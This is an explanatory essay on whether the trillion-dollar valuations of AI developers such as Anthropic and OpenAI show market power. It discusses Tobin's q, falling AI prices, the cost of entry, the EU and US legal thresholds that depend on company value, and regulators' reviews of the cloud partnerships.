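A company has market power if it can profitably keep its prices above the competitive level. Competition normally reduces unusually high profits, so investors who value a company at more than $1 trillion may be betting that something will keep its rivals out.

A company without protection from competition can be worth just as much as one with it. Suppose two companies each earn $40 billion a year in profit, and investors value both at 25 times profit, or $1 trillion. One keeps half of its $80 billion in sales as profit, while the other, in a fiercely competitive market, keeps 5% of $800 billion. Only the first looks as if it has market power, but both have the same valuation.

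AI valuations are even harder to interpret as evidence of market power. Much of the price may come from a small chance that the company becomes enormously valuable. It might well dominate its market if that happens, but a competition authority usually has to show power that exists now or will exist soon. Chip and cloud suppliers can also pay more for the shares because they profit from the company's orders, so part of the price may reflect the suppliers' profits.

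Even a high margin on each sale is weak evidence of market power when fixed costs are large. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and 50 cents to run for each task, and customers buy 10 billion tasks before a better model replaces it. The developer has to charge $1.50 a task, three times its running cost, just to break even.

### Tobin's q

Economists have a ratio that compares a company's price with what it would cost to build:

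q = market value of the company (shares and debt) ÷ cost of replacing its assets

Tobin's q is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. James Tobin used it in 1969 to explain when companies invest. If q is 2, a newcomer could spend $1 billion on the same assets and own something worth $2 billion. Newcomers should keep entering the market until prices fall and q is close to 1, so a q that stays high for many years suggests that something is keeping them out.

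In *Tobin's q Ratio and Industrial Organization* (1981), Lindenberg and Ross used the ratio to look for monopoly profits at large US companies. Companies with strong patents, such as Polaroid and Xerox, had some of the highest ratios, while steel and paper makers had some of the lowest.

Other economists doubted that a high q showed monopoly. Harold Demsetz argued in 1973 that a company may grow large and profitable because it makes things better or more cheaply, in which case breaking it up could raise prices. In *Tobin's q and the Structure-Performance Relationship* (1984), Smirlock, Gilligan and Marshall found that q rose with a company's market share but not with how concentrated its industry was. That fits Demsetz's explanation better than collusion among a few large companies.

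The cost of replacing a company's assets is also hard to measure, because accounts record machines but mostly leave out research, training runs and staff knowledge. A company that invests heavily in those will have a high q even if it earns an ordinary return on them.

Anthropic is an extreme example because it rents most of its computing. At the midpoint of its IPO price range, it was worth about $1.1 trillion excluding cash. From the start of 2025 to September 2026, it spent about $26 billion on computing and infrastructure, including nearly $10 billion in the last three months of that period, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The table uses that spending as a very crude measure of the cost of building Anthropic.

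| What counts as Anthropic's assets | Market value | Replacement cost | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the computing spending (the rest served customers and left nothing behind) | $1,100 billion | $13 billion | 85 |
| All of the computing spending | $1,100 billion | $26 billion | 42 |
| All of it, plus $161 billion of equipment leases | $1,261 billion | $187 billion | 6.7 |

The last row adds the leases to both columns, because leasing a machine is much like borrowing money to buy it. All three results are far above 1, but the largest is more than 12 times the smallest for the same company on the same day.

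Safe Superintelligence is a clearer example of why q is a poor test of market power. Its assets can hardly have cost more than the $7 billion it had raised by August 2026, so at its $32 billion valuation its q was at least about 4.5. But it had no product to sell, so it could not have been overcharging customers.

A high q is also normal early in a boom, before newcomers have had time to build. High valuations even help newcomers, who can raise billions by selling small stakes.

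### Falling prices and close rivals

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026). The paper tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later it cost $0.0004, about 1/725 as much.

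The price fell at different rates for different tasks, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games to 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics. Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), dates the start of the 13-fold rate to 2023. Earlier estimates varied far more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found a yearly fall of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another, and a second that found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold.

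A rapid fall in prices does not prove that the market is competitive, because a monopolist that always charged twice its costs would also cut its prices 13-fold if its costs fell 13-fold. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to what customers pay for finished work, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge.

Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of AI ability falls 66% a quarter at first, halving in about two months, and 32% a quarter two years later. One explanation they suggest is that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra, until rivals catch up.

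A company that kept reaching each new level of capability first could charge extra each time. Its market power would come from staying ahead, but it would still look competitive to anyone tracking the price of last year's models. This is roughly what Anthropic's investors hope for if AI systems speed up their own improvement.

Rivals have so far stayed close. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. A customer satisfied with last year's capabilities can therefore often use an open model instead of paying a frontier company.

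Losses don't rule out market power. OpenAI is still making large operating losses, and Anthropic made a small one in the first half of 2026. Both spend heavily on future models, so they could overcharge today's customers and still report a loss.

Losses can be part of a plan to gain market power. In predatory pricing, a company sells below cost until its rivals give up, then raises its prices. US courts require proof that the company had a good chance of recovering its losses. Wansley and Weinstein (2023), in *Venture Predation*, argue that early investors can profit even if the plan fails, by selling their shares to someone who believes it will work. A high valuation therefore doesn't necessarily show that early investors expected the company to recover its losses.

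The theory is hard to apply to OpenAI because well-funded rivals are still competing with it, and its investors also expect the market to grow. To make the case, an authority would need to know whether OpenAI charges customers less than it costs to serve them.

### The cost of entry

The strongest evidence of future market power is the cost of competing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure was close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times what it spent in 2023.

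Newcomers can rent computing power instead of building data centers, but they need a supplier with capacity to spare. The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all develop their own AI models and have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. They also design AI chips that other companies can use mainly through their clouds.

Scarce computing could therefore protect OpenAI and Anthropic from newcomers while leaving them dependent on their suppliers. If the suppliers used this dependence to raise prices, they would take some of the profit that investors in the AI companies expect. The suppliers' market power would then tend to lower the AI companies' valuations.

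### Where the law counts value

Competition law mostly uses size to decide which companies or deals deserve attention, and few of its tests depend on a company's value. The table gives simplified versions of the main tests.

| Rule | Main size test | Does value count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act | EU turnover or value of the company, plus users | Yes, the whole company's |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | No |
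| EU merger control | Turnover of the companies involved | No |
| German merger control | Turnover, or a deal above €400 million | Yes, the deal's |
| Austrian merger control | Turnover, or a deal above €200 million | Yes, the deal's |
| US merger filing | Deal above about $134 million in 2026 | Yes, but non-voting shares are exempt |
| UK merger control | UK turnover, or a 25% share of supply | No |

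The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 3 presumes that a company has a significant impact on the EU market if it meets a financial threshold and offers the same core service, such as a search engine or virtual assistant, in at least three member states. The company must have had either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or an average market capitalisation, "or its equivalent fair market value", of at least €75 billion in the last year.

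OpenAI could have passed only the value test for 2025, because its worldwide revenue in 2024 was about $3.5 billion, far too little for the turnover test. Its lowest valuation during 2025 was $157 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev found an average overstatement of 48%, and correcting for that leaves $106 billion, which still passes. A company with a headline valuation of €100 billion would fail after the same correction, because its fair value would be about €68 billion.

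The Digital Markets Act's gatekeeper presumption depends on users as well as value. The service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. The Act's list of core services does not include chatbots, so the European Commission would have to classify ChatGPT as one of the listed services.

In 2023 the Commission applied the value test to an unlisted company, naming TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, a gatekeeper. ByteDance objected that most of its value came from its business in China. The EU's General Court rejected that argument in 2024 because a high global value, together with TikTok's many European users, showed financial strength and the potential to make money from those users. The court did not treat the valuation as proof that TikTok could overcharge anyone.

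The EU has also designated ChatGPT under a different law. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission named it a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. That law is about risks to users and society. OpenAI now has to assess and reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

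The EU's designation of ChatGPT depended on its 159.1 million European search users, not on OpenAI's valuation. The games platform Roblox is worth far less than OpenAI. It crossed the same threshold of 45 million users that day, with 46.6 million, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*.

Germany and Austria added their deal-value tests in 2017. Facebook had bought WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, when WhatsApp had too little revenue to meet the usual turnover tests. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, about 0.05% of the company would cost more than Germany's €400 million threshold. But the test applies only if the buyer also gains a large stake or real influence and the target has substantial operations in the country. Germany's competition authority decided in 2023 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was outside its merger rules,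 because OpenAI had too little business in Germany when Microsoft gained its influence.

US law requires companies to report large deals before completing them, but non-voting shares don't count until the holder converts them into voting ones. So the suppliers that bought $26 billion of non-voting shares when Anthropic listed probably didn't have to report their purchases first, although the total was nearly 200 times the reporting threshold.

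### What regulators examined in the AI partnerships

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The FTC's staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic.

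The staff were concerned about what the investors could do and learn. At least one partnership gave the cloud company a right to equal treatment, which stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own service first. One cloud company could see its partner's weekly revenue, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. The developers also had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud, which made it harder to switch providers.

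The staff identified three dangers for competition: cloud companies might limit other developers' access to computing, developers might become locked in to one supplier, and cloud companies might use confidential information to build competing products. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. The staff cautioned that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and it reached no view on whether anyone had broken the law.

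The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked the narrower question of whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. UK law distinguishes the ability to influence a company's policy from the ability to decide it. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019, which was too long ago for the CMA to review. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained control.

The decision, the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), weighs three sources of power:

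- **Investment and governance.** Microsoft was the largest investor but could not appoint a director. It learned of Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023 less than an hour before the public did, and its support for his return was influential but not decisive.
- **Computing.** Microsoft had been the only supplier, and its internal documents showed that this let it put pressure on OpenAI. In January 2025 it agreed that OpenAI could buy some computing elsewhere.
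- **Intellectual property.** Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and could influence some of OpenAI's deals with other companies.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence but not control, so it had no power to review the partnership. It added that this did not rule out competition concerns.

OpenAI's $157 billion valuation appears in the published text, which leaves out confidential passages, only in the headline of a news story cited in a footnote. But the funding round behind that valuation counted as evidence against Microsoft's control of OpenAI, because it showed that OpenAI could raise money from others and depended less on Microsoft.

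Revenue mattered more than valuation in the CMA's review of Amazon and Anthropic, which it closed in 2024. Anthropic was already worth billions of dollars, but its UK sales were too small to meet the turnover test, and the companies' combined share of supply was too low to meet the share-of-supply test. The CMA also cleared Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral AI. According to the law firm Weil, that decision still matters because it explains how a supply contract alone could give one company influence over another.

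Regulators have done little about the partnerships since then. The FTC published its report days before a change of administration, and *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, called the report's significance uncertain. The companies themselves changed some of the terms that worried regulators. Microsoft, for example, no longer has the right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

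The reviews therefore focused mostly on contractual rights, which could miss a problem with large stakes that carry no votes. Before the listing, Anthropic expected Google to own 13.7% of its shares. O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, explain why a stake like this can weaken competition even if the owner has no say in the company. If Google wins a customer who would have earned Anthropic $100 in profit, Google's stake loses about $13.70 in value. Google therefore has slightly less reason to undercut Anthropic on price. The effect's size depends on Google's percentage and on how many customers choose between the two companies, and it would be the same whether Anthropic was worth $1 trillion or $2 trillion.
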